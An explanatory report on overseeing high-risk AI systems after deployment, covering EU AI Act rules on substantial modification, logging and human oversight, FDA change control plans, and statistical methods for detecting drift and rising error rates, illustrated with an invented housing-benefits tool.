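Article 3 of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment.

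Ferrario tests this idea on an invented emergency department that uses AI to sort patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and adds a module that explains each result. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations for different patients start to look alike and become useless for talking to families. The provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

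A new assessment looks due in this case because the provider had not planned the changes, and the useless explanations bear on the Act's requirement that deployers be able to interpret the output. The need for one depends on whether the old evidence still covers the system in use, which can be decided without settling what makes a system "the same" in a philosophical sense. The case therefore does not show that the Act provides no way to tell when an updated system is still the same system. Ferrario accepts that the Act deals with identity over time.

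The word "affected" is harder to interpret. Schnurr lists changes that a company might make without much thought: retraining on the last twelve months of job applications, which may slightly shift accuracy between demographic groups; lowering the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page; or replacing the language model with a newer version. Each could count as maintenance or as a substantial modification. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds that changes to the interface, the stop procedure and the roles of overseers can also matter for conformity, so a provider cannot look only at the model.

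Under a rule of thumb that Schnurr takes from the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a change is substantial if the first risk assessment did not allow for it, or if it adds a danger or makes an existing one worse, so that people need extra protection. The provider need not repeat tests on parts the change does not affect. In mid-2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines for AI. Meanwhile, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that providers write down how they distinguish relevant changes from minor ones in their own setting. Providers are better placed if they do this before an update.

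Ferrario would go further and combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one score with a few levels. A drop to a lower level would prompt a reassessment but small changes within a level would not, which would prevent many false alarms. However, a gain in accuracy could then make up for a loss of fairness to older patients, and under the Act, exceeding one requirement does not excuse falling short of another. Separate limits, like those in the housing tool's specification, seem safer.

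Ferrario's argument is stronger for two products on sale at the same time. If the housing tool's maker also sells it to other councils under other names, and it fails in one city, a regulator has to decide whether the warning covers the other councils' versions. Providers must give each system a name, a type and a traceable reference, but the Act contains no test for deciding when two products with different names count as the same system.

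Schnurr's hospital example is more troubling than either of these problems. One AI tool estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward alarm uses that estimate to set its sensitivity. The maker of the risk tool recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The scores sent to the alarm now mean something different, so it may respond too late, although nobody has changed the alarm itself. Under the legal test, probably neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The hospital may be the only organisation that can see both systems, and neither maker has to document how the two behave together.

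### Approving changes in advance

A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43 explicitly applies this rule to systems that keep learning in use, as long as the technical documentation describes the changes and how the system will stay compliant. The housing tool's retraining every three months is a planned change of this kind.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more formal version called a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the manufacturer should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The law firm Ropes &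 Gray (2024), writing about an earlier edition, explains that the FDA authorises these modifications as part of the first marketing application, so the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

For example, the maker of a tool that looks for bleeding on adults' brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new models of scanner. It would test every version on the same set of scans and release only those that missed no more bleeds than the previous version. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, the company could issue such updates for years, but it could not use the plan to extend the tool to children's scans.

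In the US, FDA staff review the plan before the product goes on sale and can object if it is too loose. In the EU, an independent body does something similar for many medical devices, but the housing tool's maker would approve its own plan. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. If the company planned for "retraining on any claims data", hardly any later retraining would count as substantial. The FDA's guidance is not law, and the law firm Knobbe Martens points out that it creates no enforceable duties, but manufacturers have good reason to take it seriously because they need the agency's authorisation to sell.

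Both systems depend on predicting changes in advance. Ferrario thinks it is practically impossible to anticipate every acceptable change, especially for generative AI. A system that learns in use can also change in ways nobody predicted while staying within its stated limits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not yet said whether such a change counts as "foreseen". Schnurr's reading, that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, seems the most workable, because a provider can state a maximum error rate in advance but cannot describe everything the system will learn. Neither kind of plan covers drift, which can raise the error rate without any change to the software.

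### What the logs must record

The office needs a record to compare the specification with what happened. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most systems, it specifies the purposes of the logs and lets the provider choose what data to record. The logs must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. A useful entry for the housing tool would include the time, the claim number, the software version, the documents the tool read, its result and the caseworker's later finding. The analyst would need the version number to link a jump in errors to an update.

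The Act has more exact logging requirements for remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Because the minimum includes images only for matches, investigators can use it to study false matches but not to see images of people the system failed to recognise.

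Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, compared with ten years for technical documentation. If the office keeps its logs for only six months, a tenant who challenges an eviction after nine months may find that the relevant entries are gone, and the analyst could not compare this spring's errors with last spring's. Six months is only a minimum, because Osborne Clarke's text also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". An office whose decisions people can contest for a year should keep its logs for at least that long.

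Two draft standards would add detail. CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18229-1, the European draft on logging, to their members for comment in May 2026. Its table of contents, on the page linked from StandICT.eu's entry, lists separate clauses for events that suggest a hazard, events that suggest a substantial modification, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that is also unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 10 February 2026 as the end of the vote on the ISO/IEC draft and 14 June 2027 as the standard's publication date. If the publication date holds, providers of systems for the listed uses will have the final text for less than six months before their duties begin.

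Under ISO/IEC 24970, organisations should choose which events to log according to risk and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The standard lists three kinds of trigger for an entry: ordinary operation (such as a software error or an unusual input), automated monitoring (such as a warning of drift or bias) and human intervention. It also states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The housing tool's maker, for instance, might not have thought to record each claimant's type of employment until self-employed people began to apply, and it could not add that field to earlier entries.

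### Why a complete log may not prove that oversight was possible

Suppose the housing tool approves a faulty claim at 10:02 and the payment leaves at 10:03. The log records both events, and the office can prove that nobody has altered it. A court wants to know whether a caseworker could have stopped the payment. That depends on whether someone was on duty, had permission to block payments and had a working way to do it within that minute, none of which the log shows.

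Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, generalizes this problem into a rule that a record can support a yes-or-no finding about a particular event only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses and contains the relationship on which the answer depends. In Janssen's example, one AI agent may read confidential papers about a company deal, and another may send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that each agent did something it was allowed to do, but it cannot show whether information from the papers reached the traders, because it does not record where the content of the messages came from.

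The rule is arguably close to a truism, since nobody can read a fact from a record that omits it. Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if the logs in use already contain enough information. The paper proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare log, one using a log that also records where data came from, and one using a fully classified record. It reports no results yet.

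An investigator may be able to find the missing facts by combining the housing log with the staff rota, the list of permissions and the payment system's settings. This would reduce the problem, but the office would have to keep those records for as long as the log and keep the systems' clocks synchronised. Article 12 covers only what the AI system can record. A manager who keeps a perfect log but overwrites the rota every month would struggle to show who could have intervened. Even proof that a caseworker had the time and authority to intervene would not show that she paid attention.

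### Logging and privacy

A more detailed log is more useful to investigators but reveals more about the people in it. A full record of housing claims would include incomes, addresses and family circumstances. EU privacy law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act lets data-protection law override the six-month minimum for keeping logs, but it does not specify which details the office can leave out.

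Removing names and other identifying details reduces the exposure, but an analyst who cannot link an entry to a claimant cannot correct that person's claim. If the office deletes age and nationality, she cannot check whether the tool treats some groups worse than others. Staff also have an interest in what is recorded, because an entry showing that a caseworker spent four seconds on a claim is both evidence about oversight and surveillance of an employee.

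The office could record the types of document instead of copying the documents, use claim numbers instead of names, and let only a few people see the list that matches numbers to names. That log would be enough for counting errors, but an investigator who wants to know why the tool misread a payslip would need the payslip itself, so the office should keep the claim file at least as long as the log.

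## Detecting departures from intended operation

With a specification and a log, the analyst in the invented housing office can count the tool's errors, but she still has to decide how many are too many. She expects about six needless flags among each day's 200 claims. If she counts twelve one Tuesday, she has little reason to suspect a fault, because a tool working as the company promised would have a day at least that bad about once in 54 working days. If she counts twelve again on Wednesday, she should suspect one, because the probability of two such days in a row by chance is only about one in 3,000.

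Someone has to choose in advance what to measure, how many cases to check and which results should cause concern, because these judgments are easier to make before something goes wrong than after.

### What the guidance tells organisations to measure

The Australian government has one of the more detailed lists of monitoring requirements. *Statement 38* of the Digital Transformation Agency's AI technical standard sets out twelve criteria that agencies must meet, numbered 128 to 139. The first two cover procedure. Agencies must test the system periodically after deployment and have a clear framework for managing any issues (128), and they must monitor it as its operating procedures specify, with operators who understand when, why and how to intervene (129). The other ten specify what agencies must monitor.

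Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The table below roughly matches the Australian criteria to these categories and gives a possible measure for the housing office in each row.

| NIST category | Question | Australian criteria | Possible measure in the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Periodic tests (128), performance and drift (130) | Share of claims the tool gets wrong |
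| Operational | Is the service consistent? | System health (131), reliability (133), costs (137) | Hours when the tool was unavailable |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Human-machine collaboration (134), transparency and explainability (136) | Share of flags that caseworkers overturn |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Safety, including misuse (132), security (138) | Staff opening claims they have no reason to see |
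| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply? | Compliance (139) | Log entries missing or deleted too early |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Unintended consequences (135) | Districts where applications have fallen |

Some of the Australian criteria cover more than error rates. Under criterion 134, agencies assess whether their human oversight works, and the standard suggests that interviewing people face to face or watching them use the system may be more informative than a low-cost survey. Criterion 135 covers ways for the public to complain or contest an outcome, anonymously if necessary. It also advises agencies to look for missing data, such as data from demographic groups that are not using the system. The housing tool's error rate might even improve if elderly tenants gave up on the online form and stopped applying.

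Neither document sets an error rate, a sample size or an interval between tests. This is reasonable, since a benefits tool and a brain scanner need different ones. But it also means an agency could meet criterion 130, which requires "pre-defined metrics" for performance and drift, with a metric too coarse to detect any fault its system is likely to have.

### What EU providers must collect

Article 72 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data has to show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for such systems, which cover accuracy, logging and human oversight. The housing tool's maker would therefore have to find out how often the tool is wrong and whether team leaders can still switch it off.

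Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. That could help with Schnurr's example of the hospital alarm and the risk scores it relies on, although each company would need information from the other. The duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers, so a company that sells a tool to the police may know less about the tool's failures than one that sells to shops.

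The 2026 amendment dropped the compulsory template for monitoring plans, which had been due by 2 February 2026 along with a list of elements that every plan had to include. That date had already passed when the amendment became law. Only a recital describes the replacement as voluntary, while Article 72 mentions just "guidance, including a template". An earlier European Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, listed the voluntary template among the Commission's work for 2026, well ahead of the deadline that the amendment set.

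The duty to monitor remains after the change, but without a compulsory list of elements, makers of similar tools can choose different measures. This suits the makers but makes it harder for a city to compare their products or for a regulator to compare their plans.

Providers that add the AI elements to an existing product-safety plan must make sure that the result protects people equally well. Financial institutions have the same option for some systems, such as those for credit scoring. (The paragraph that allows this still refers to integrating the elements "using the template", although the template is optional.) The option most obviously suits medical devices. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* that an EU coordination group for device regulation published guidance in December 2025 on how manufacturers should set up a postmarket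 surveillance system, write the plan and carry out its activities. The maker of an AI scanner could start from that guidance.

### Comparing inputs with a baseline

The quickest check is for the organisation to compare the system's current inputs or scores with those recorded during testing, which it can do without knowing the right answers. Banks have long done this with credit scorecards, which estimate how likely a customer is to stop repaying a loan. A bank cannot count the defaults until the outcome period ends, typically after twelve months, so it looks for earlier warning signs in its applicants' characteristics. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index as something of an industry standard for this purpose.

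Suppose the housing tool gives every claim a score for how suspicious its documents look and flags the highest scores. During testing, the company divided the scores into four bands, each containing 25 percent of claims. This month, from the lowest band to the highest, the shares are 15, 20, 28 and 37 percent. For each band, the analyst takes the change in the share and multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one. Then she adds up the results:

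$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the old share of band $j$ and $p_j$ is the new one. The lowest band contributes (0.15 − 0.25) × ln(0.15/0.25), or about 0.051. The others contribute 0.011, 0.003 and 0.047, so the index is about 0.11, compared with zero if the shares had not changed.

By a common convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and a higher value indicates a major shift. The housing tool's 0.11 is just inside the middle range. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2.

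A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for the number of cases. If nothing had changed, an index calculated from only 40 claims would still exceed 0.1 roughly one time in four, while one calculated from a month's claims almost never would. An ordinary significance test corrects for sample size, but in large samples it detects changes too small to matter. With 100,000 claims, a shift of half a percentage point from one band to another would be statistically significant, though the index would be only 0.0002. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss both problems and suggest measures of the size of a change, including a simple one based on how much the old and new distributions overlap.

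An index of 0.11 shows that the scores have moved, but not why. The office may be receiving more claims with contradictory papers, in which case the tool is working as intended. Or a large local employer may have redesigned its payslips, so that sound claims now look suspicious. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking, in which a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes. The extra enquiry on each customer's file makes them look riskier, although their actual risk has not changed. Someone therefore has to investigate which kind of change has occurred.

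The index can also miss a change. Two shifts in the applicants may push the overall score in opposite directions and cancel out, which is a reason to compare each input separately as well. Worse, the correct answer may change while the inputs stay the same. If the city stopped accepting bank statements older than two months, the same claims would get the same scores and the index would stay near zero, but the tool would be accepting papers the office should now reject. Somebody has to check the tool's answers to detect this kind of change.

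### Auditing a sample of decisions

In an audit of labelled samples, an analyst draws claims at random from everything the tool has processed, including claims it did not flag. An experienced caseworker decides what the right result would have been, preferably without seeing the tool's answer, since people tend to agree with a machine's answer once they have seen it. A colleague repeats some of the checks, because caseworkers make mistakes too. The analyst then compares the caseworkers' answers with the tool's.

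Suppose the office audits ten claims a day, or 50 a week, instead of the 20 a week in its specification. At the promised error rate of 4 percent, it should find about two errors a week. The office can plot the weekly count on a control chart, a graph that factories have used for about a century to tell ordinary variation from trouble. The chart has one line at two errors and another at just over six, which is three standard deviations higher. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual chance variation, is about 1.4 errors here. A week with seven or more errors calls for an investigation.

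If the tool's error rate stays at 4 percent, this chart will raise a false alarm only about once in five years. The tradeoff is that it reacts slowly to small changes. If the error rate rose to 6 percent, only about 3 percent of weeks would produce seven errors, so the alarm would take 35 weeks on average.

A cumulative chart is better at detecting a small, lasting rise in errors. Each week, the analyst adds the number of errors above 2.5 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total fall below zero. Starting from zero, weeks with 3, 4, 2 and 4 errors would bring the total to 3, although no single week would stand out. The analyst investigates when the total passes a limit set beforehand.

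### How many cases are enough?

Whatever chart she uses, there is a limit to what ten checks a day can reveal. She wants to know whether the error rate has risen from 4 to 6 percent. She accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it has not, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing if it has. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, explains the usual approach, which approximates the exact calculation with the bell-shaped normal curve. For a test that looks only for a rise, the number of cases is

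$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the old error rate and $p_1$ the new one. The constant 1.645 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With 0.04 and 0.06, the answer is about 680 cases. The analyst would raise the alarm if she found 36 or more errors among them, compared with the 27 she would expect at the old rate.

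At ten checks a day, that takes 68 working days, or more than three months. In that time the tool would process 13,600 claims and make about 270 more errors than the specification allows. Applying the same formula to other cases shows that the size of the rise matters a great deal.

| Error rate rises from 4 percent to | Cases needed | Working days at 10 checks a day | Working days at 50 checks a day |
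|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 2,560 | 256 | 51 |
| 6 percent | about 680 | 68 | 14 |
| 8 percent | about 190 | 19 | 4 |

If each check takes fifteen minutes, ten a day take two and a half hours of an experienced caseworker's time. Fifty would require more than one full-time employee, which is a lot of staff time for a tool that the office bought to save work.

The office has much better information about one type of error, needless flags. Caseworkers already check every flag, so the analyst can count the needless ones among all 1,000 weekly claims without an extra audit. At a rate of 3 percent, she expects 30 a week. If the rate rose to 5 percent, there would be about 50, and a control chart with a limit of 46 would probably detect the increase in the first week.

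Faulty claims that the tool fails to flag are far harder to track. If they rose from 1 to 3 percent of claims, the original programme of 20 unflagged claims a week would find about three every five weeks instead of one. The formula is also unreliable for rates this low. NIST suggests at least 500 cases for an approximate test at a rate of 1 percent, which would take the office 25 weeks to collect. The office would therefore soon notice if the tool was delaying valid claims, but it might pay invalid claims for half a year before detecting the problem.

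### Errors that fall on one group

A subgroup check repeats the audit for particular groups, such as older tenants or people who submit documents in another language. If claimants over 65 file ten of the 200 daily claims, a random audit of ten claims a day would include one of these claims every two days on average. It would need more than five years to collect 680.

The office could instead audit every claim from that group for a while. That would reduce the wait to 68 days but use all ten daily checks. When the analyst combines these results with others to estimate the overall error rate, she has to weight the older group at 5 percent, or the extra checks will distort the average.

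Severe failures are much easier to find. When the tool was first used on claims from self-employed people, it got six in ten wrong. If the true error rate had been 4 percent, the chance of finding three or more errors in ten checked claims would have been below 1 percent, so a morning spent checking ten of these claims would have exposed the problem. The difficulty was knowing which group to check. An organisation can therefore detect severe failures by checking a small sample from each new group it admits, although a sample of that size would be little help in detecting a small rise in errors.

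Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. If an analyst tests ten groups separately, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look bad by luck. She can demand stronger evidence from each test, which will delay the discovery of real problems, or treat a first alarm as a reason to collect more cases from that group. The second option seems better when a check takes little effort and the harm is serious.

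### What "continuous" can mean

One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The answer depends on what the organisation measures. Software can recalculate the stability index after every claim and record every minute of downtime. The estimated error rate, however, can be updated only as fast as people can establish the right answers. With ten checks a day, a rise from 4 to 6 percent will probably take months to show, even on a dashboard that updates every second.

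Article 72 requires providers to evaluate the "continuous compliance" of their systems. This wording requires the compliance to be continuous, not the measurement, so providers can rely on periodic audits as long as these are frequent and large enough to support the conclusion that the system still complies.

More frequent testing can make matters worse if nobody adjusts the statistics. If an analyst runs a new test every week, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, she has a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 50 weeks. After the third or fourth, her team leader may stop taking them seriously. Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data while controlling the total risk of a false alarm, but the analyst has to choose one before she starts.

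Instead of promising "continuous monitoring", an organisation could more usefully state how large a fault it expects to detect and how long detection would take. The housing office could write that it has an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise in its error rate from 4 to 6 percent within 68 working days. Managers may well find that unacceptable and pay for more checks. Few of the guidance documents call for anything like this, which is unfortunate because such a statement would immediately expose a token monitoring programme.

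Some events, such as a software update, a change in the rules or a new group of claimants, should prompt a check regardless of the regular schedule. NIST's participants asked whether the timing of monitoring should depend on events, regular intervals or both. The housing tool needs both, since its worst failure followed a decision by the office itself, and the date of that decision was known without statistics.

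Providers can often detect a fault sooner than their customers. If 30 offices used the housing tool and each audited ten claims a day, the company could collect 680 cases in less than three days. This is perhaps the best practical argument for Article 72. Each office would still need its own checks, because the pooled figure would hide a fault confined to one city. Pooling also works only if the offices send their results and define an error in the same way, and a common template would have helped with this.

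### Connecting an alarm to a response

An alarm is of little use unless someone has decided how to respond to it. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring*, guidance for British police forces, recommends thresholds that, when crossed, trigger human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the force's ethics committee. It also advises forces to retrain and retest tools regularly even if no threshold has been crossed, to test riskier tools more, and to watch for suppliers' upgrades.

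The housing office might write its own rules like this:

If the monthly stability index exceeds 0.1, the analyst finds out within three days which documents have changed. If it exceeds 0.25, she also doubles the daily audit. If caseworkers overturn 47 or more flags in a week, she tells the team leader and the company the same day. If the audit finds 36 errors in 680 claims, the team leader decides within one day whether to restrict the tool. Any error that contributes to an eviction notice goes to the team leader at once.

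The rules call for investigation when the scores change and for action once extra errors are proven, because the evidence is stronger in the second case. The eviction rule needs no statistics, since one case is serious enough to require a response. Each rule also names the person to call, so the analyst does not have to work this out when the count reaches 47.

Retraining should not be automatic, though the police guidance lists it among the responses that crossing a threshold will trigger. New training data may help if the payslips have changed. But if a supplier's update broke the part of the tool that reads dates, retraining could waste weeks, and the office should instead ask for the previous version back.

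### The obstacles that practitioners describe

Some of these difficulties appear in the NIST report's survey of papers and workshops. The staff began with 23 of the 87 papers, used three language models to help draft categories, and then revised them. The three workshops were for federal agencies (33 participants), outside experts (26), and members of NIST's AI Consortium (157). Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. This method can show what worries people who work on monitoring, but not how common each problem is.

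The lack of reliable right answers was a notable barrier. Such answers are often late, expensive or never available. The housing office largely avoids this problem because a caseworker can settle most claims in a few minutes. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. For a chatbot that gives general advice, there may be no agreed right answer. Participants also reported that they often did not know which baseline to start from, how large a departure should trigger a review, or what to do after finding an anomaly.

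It is hard to expand human checking as fast as a product's use grows. Some participants wondered how human reviewers should work alongside a language model that judges another system's answers. Such a model could check all 200 claims instead of ten, but the office would have to audit it as well. If both models misread the new payslips in the same way, the error count would be misleadingly low.

Rao and colleagues found that information often fails to reach the people who need it. Developers may not know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and report it. Deployers may be unable to see what an outside supplier's application does with their data. Logs can be scattered across several companies' computers, and a company's privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing its logs. Employees sometimes use a personal account with another tool instead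 of the approved one, which leaves their employer with nothing to monitor.

Participants also said that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring features if customers will not pay for them, and that companies that report incidents may suffer for it. Hiring people with the right skills is difficult. One participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident.

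The participants mentioned two further problems familiar from other fields. Organisations tend to measure what is easy to measure instead of what they need to know. And once a number becomes a target, people start to manipulate it. If the housing office rewarded caseworkers for a low rate of needless flags, some of them would probably find fault with good papers.

Workshop participants talked relatively more about how people interact with AI systems, while a larger share of the excerpts from papers concerned security. The NIST staff suggest that these interactions may be underexplored. That seems plausible, though the difference could also reflect who came to the workshops.

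### Evidence from medical AI

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review which found that only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The 9 percent figure counts tools with a monitoring plan. The share of tools that somebody monitors could be higher, because a manufacturer might monitor its product without having included a plan, and a hospital might run its own checks. It could also be lower, because a plan on file doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out. Still, 9 percent is strikingly low for an industry that has long monitored products after sale, so less regulated sectors probably don't do much better.

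Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a fall in performance. They also want methods that need fewer labeled cases, because in medicine labeling may require a specialist's time. Separating the tests is sensible because the housing tool's stability index and its audit can easily disagree, and an office that relied on only one would miss whatever only the other could detect.

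*A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents MedLog, a system for recording what medical AI tools do in everyday use, and reports on several deployments. A deployment in New York is an example of what monitoring can catch. Severe weather led more patients to miss their appointments, and the accuracy of a model that predicts missed appointments fell. The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who misses an appointment than to one who attends. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

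If the model had no weather data among its inputs, the patients on a snowy day would have looked the same as on any other, and comparing inputs with the baseline could have shown nothing wrong. The fault was also temporary, so a monthly average could have hidden it completely. Retraining the model on a week of blizzards might have made it worse in spring, so clinic staff would have done better to set its predictions aside until the roads were clear.

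Researchers in San Diego used MedLog records from a language-model system to test whether its errors and rate of agreement differed between patient groups and types of care. Such subgroup checks on real cases are possible only if the log contains the information that defines the groups. The paper makes a good case that these records reveal things that tests before deployment cannot. Determining whether patients benefited from someone noticing them is a separate and harder task.

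Hospitals also have older ways of learning about problems, such as user complaints and investigations of sentinel events (unexpected cases of death or serious harm). *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes these as unlikely to be sufficient on their own for generative AI. One reason is that doctors and patients change how they phrase their questions as they get used to a model, so the inputs increasingly differ from those in the original tests. A patient who receives a fluent but wrong answer may also not realize there is anything to complain about.

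The paper divides monitoring much as the AI Act does. Developers track drift and the system's stability, while the organisations that adopt it check whether it is safe in their own clinics or for their own users. In the long term, monitoring should extend to patients' health. For that, a developer would have to connect its model's answers with what happened to patients months later, and the two sets of records often belong to different organisations that cannot easily share them.

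## Building systems so that people can intervene

Whether people can act on a fault depends heavily on design choices made long before it appears. Clinic staff, for example, can set aside a model's predictions during a blizzard only if the booking software lets them work without the model. Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates such choices for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's text, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot excuse poor training data by promising that a person will catch the mistakes.

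Article 14 is unusually concrete by the Act's standards. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 12 requirements, and four raters judged that eight of these address a specific way AI can go wrong, such as a missing stop function. Across Articles 9 to 15, only 27 of 87 requirements did so, and the rest concerned procedures and paperwork. The raters were all AI specialists at one institution, so lawyers might classify some requirements differently.

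### The five abilities that a designer must support

The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

People need more than an error rate to understand a tool's limits. The specification of the invented housing tool gives an error rate of 4 percent. If 3 percent of claims have faulty papers, the tool flags about ten of the 200 daily claims, and six of those flags are wrong. A caseworker who saw only the error rate could easily think that 96 flags in 100 were right. The designer should show the share of wrong flags on the screen where caseworkers check flags, and should make the tool reject claims from groups it does not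 cover. The team leader also needs a page with the weekly counts so that he can notice when they change.

Some providers will struggle to explain the limits of their products. As *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* points out, a provider that builds on another company's language model may not be able to get the technical information it needs about that model. An employer who buys the recruitment tool then has to oversee a system that the provider only partly understands.

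The Act requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the login screen might satisfy that wording, but staff can read a warning every day and still approve outputs without checking them. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a better measure, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. In its example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision about a real case.

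The housing tool's maker could also reduce the bias in live use without planting anything. Caseworkers check about 50 flagged claims a week, and the specification also requires 20 random checks of unflagged ones. The software could mix the two in one queue and show the tool's answer only after the caseworker has recorded her own, so that she could not assume every claim is suspect. This would take longer because she would have to read every document instead of going straight to the ones the tool named.

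AESIA advises designers to help overseers interpret output by moving from the general picture to the single case, suiting the language to each reader, and using counterfactuals, which state what would have to change to get a different result. The housing tool could show a payslip for €1,900 next to a bank deposit of €1,650 and add that it would not have flagged the claim if the two had matched. A caseworker might then see that the employer had deducted the cost of a travel pass. If the tool showed only "Documents inconsistent: 0.83", she would have to find the discrepancy herself. AESIA also wants such systems to explain to families, in plain language, why they were refused aid and what would have led to approval.

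Article 14 distinguishes between disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A caseworker who disregards the housing tool's output decides the claim as if the tool had produced nothing. If she overrides it, she replaces the tool's flag with her own finding. If she reverses it, she must undo something that has already happened, such as a payment or a letter to the tenant. Reversal is by far the hardest to build, because the money has already moved through a bank's system that the tool's maker does not control. A simpler design would hold each payment until the next morning, giving staff a few hours to cancel it before any money moves.

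Interface design can discourage people from overriding a system. If accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, tired people will accept it. AESIA recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision, which software can do automatically whether the person accepts or rejects the flag. Overseers also need to see the outputs they might reject. For example, a recruiter who receives only a shortlist cannot add back a good applicant whom the software left out.

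### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The housing tool's maker can build the combined queue, the payment delay and the switch for each group of claimants, but the office has to supply the caseworkers, their time and someone with authority to use the switch. AESIA would have the provider build the mechanisms for each level of autonomy and let the deployer choose the level.

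This division makes sense, because a software company cannot set its customers' staff schedules. But it also lets the provider nominally address a risk with little effort. Building a payment delay takes engineers several weeks, whereas adding "staff should review unflagged claims before payment" to the instructions takes a minute and leaves the office with 190 more claims to read each day. The Act lets a provider use either kind of measure, and the words "where technically feasible" do not clearly prevent this choice. The European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may limit this practice. Its table of contents, linked from StandICT.eu's entry, lists clauses on the conditions for leaving measures to deployers and on limits to the remaining risk.

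For remote biometric identification, the Act itself sets one measure. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match.

The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more false matches when neither influences the other. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If they judge independently, both will confirm only about one in 100. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten, even though the office is paying two people. A designer can hide the first answer until the second reviewer has finished, and can block the software from releasing a match before then. The draft standard has clauses on both.

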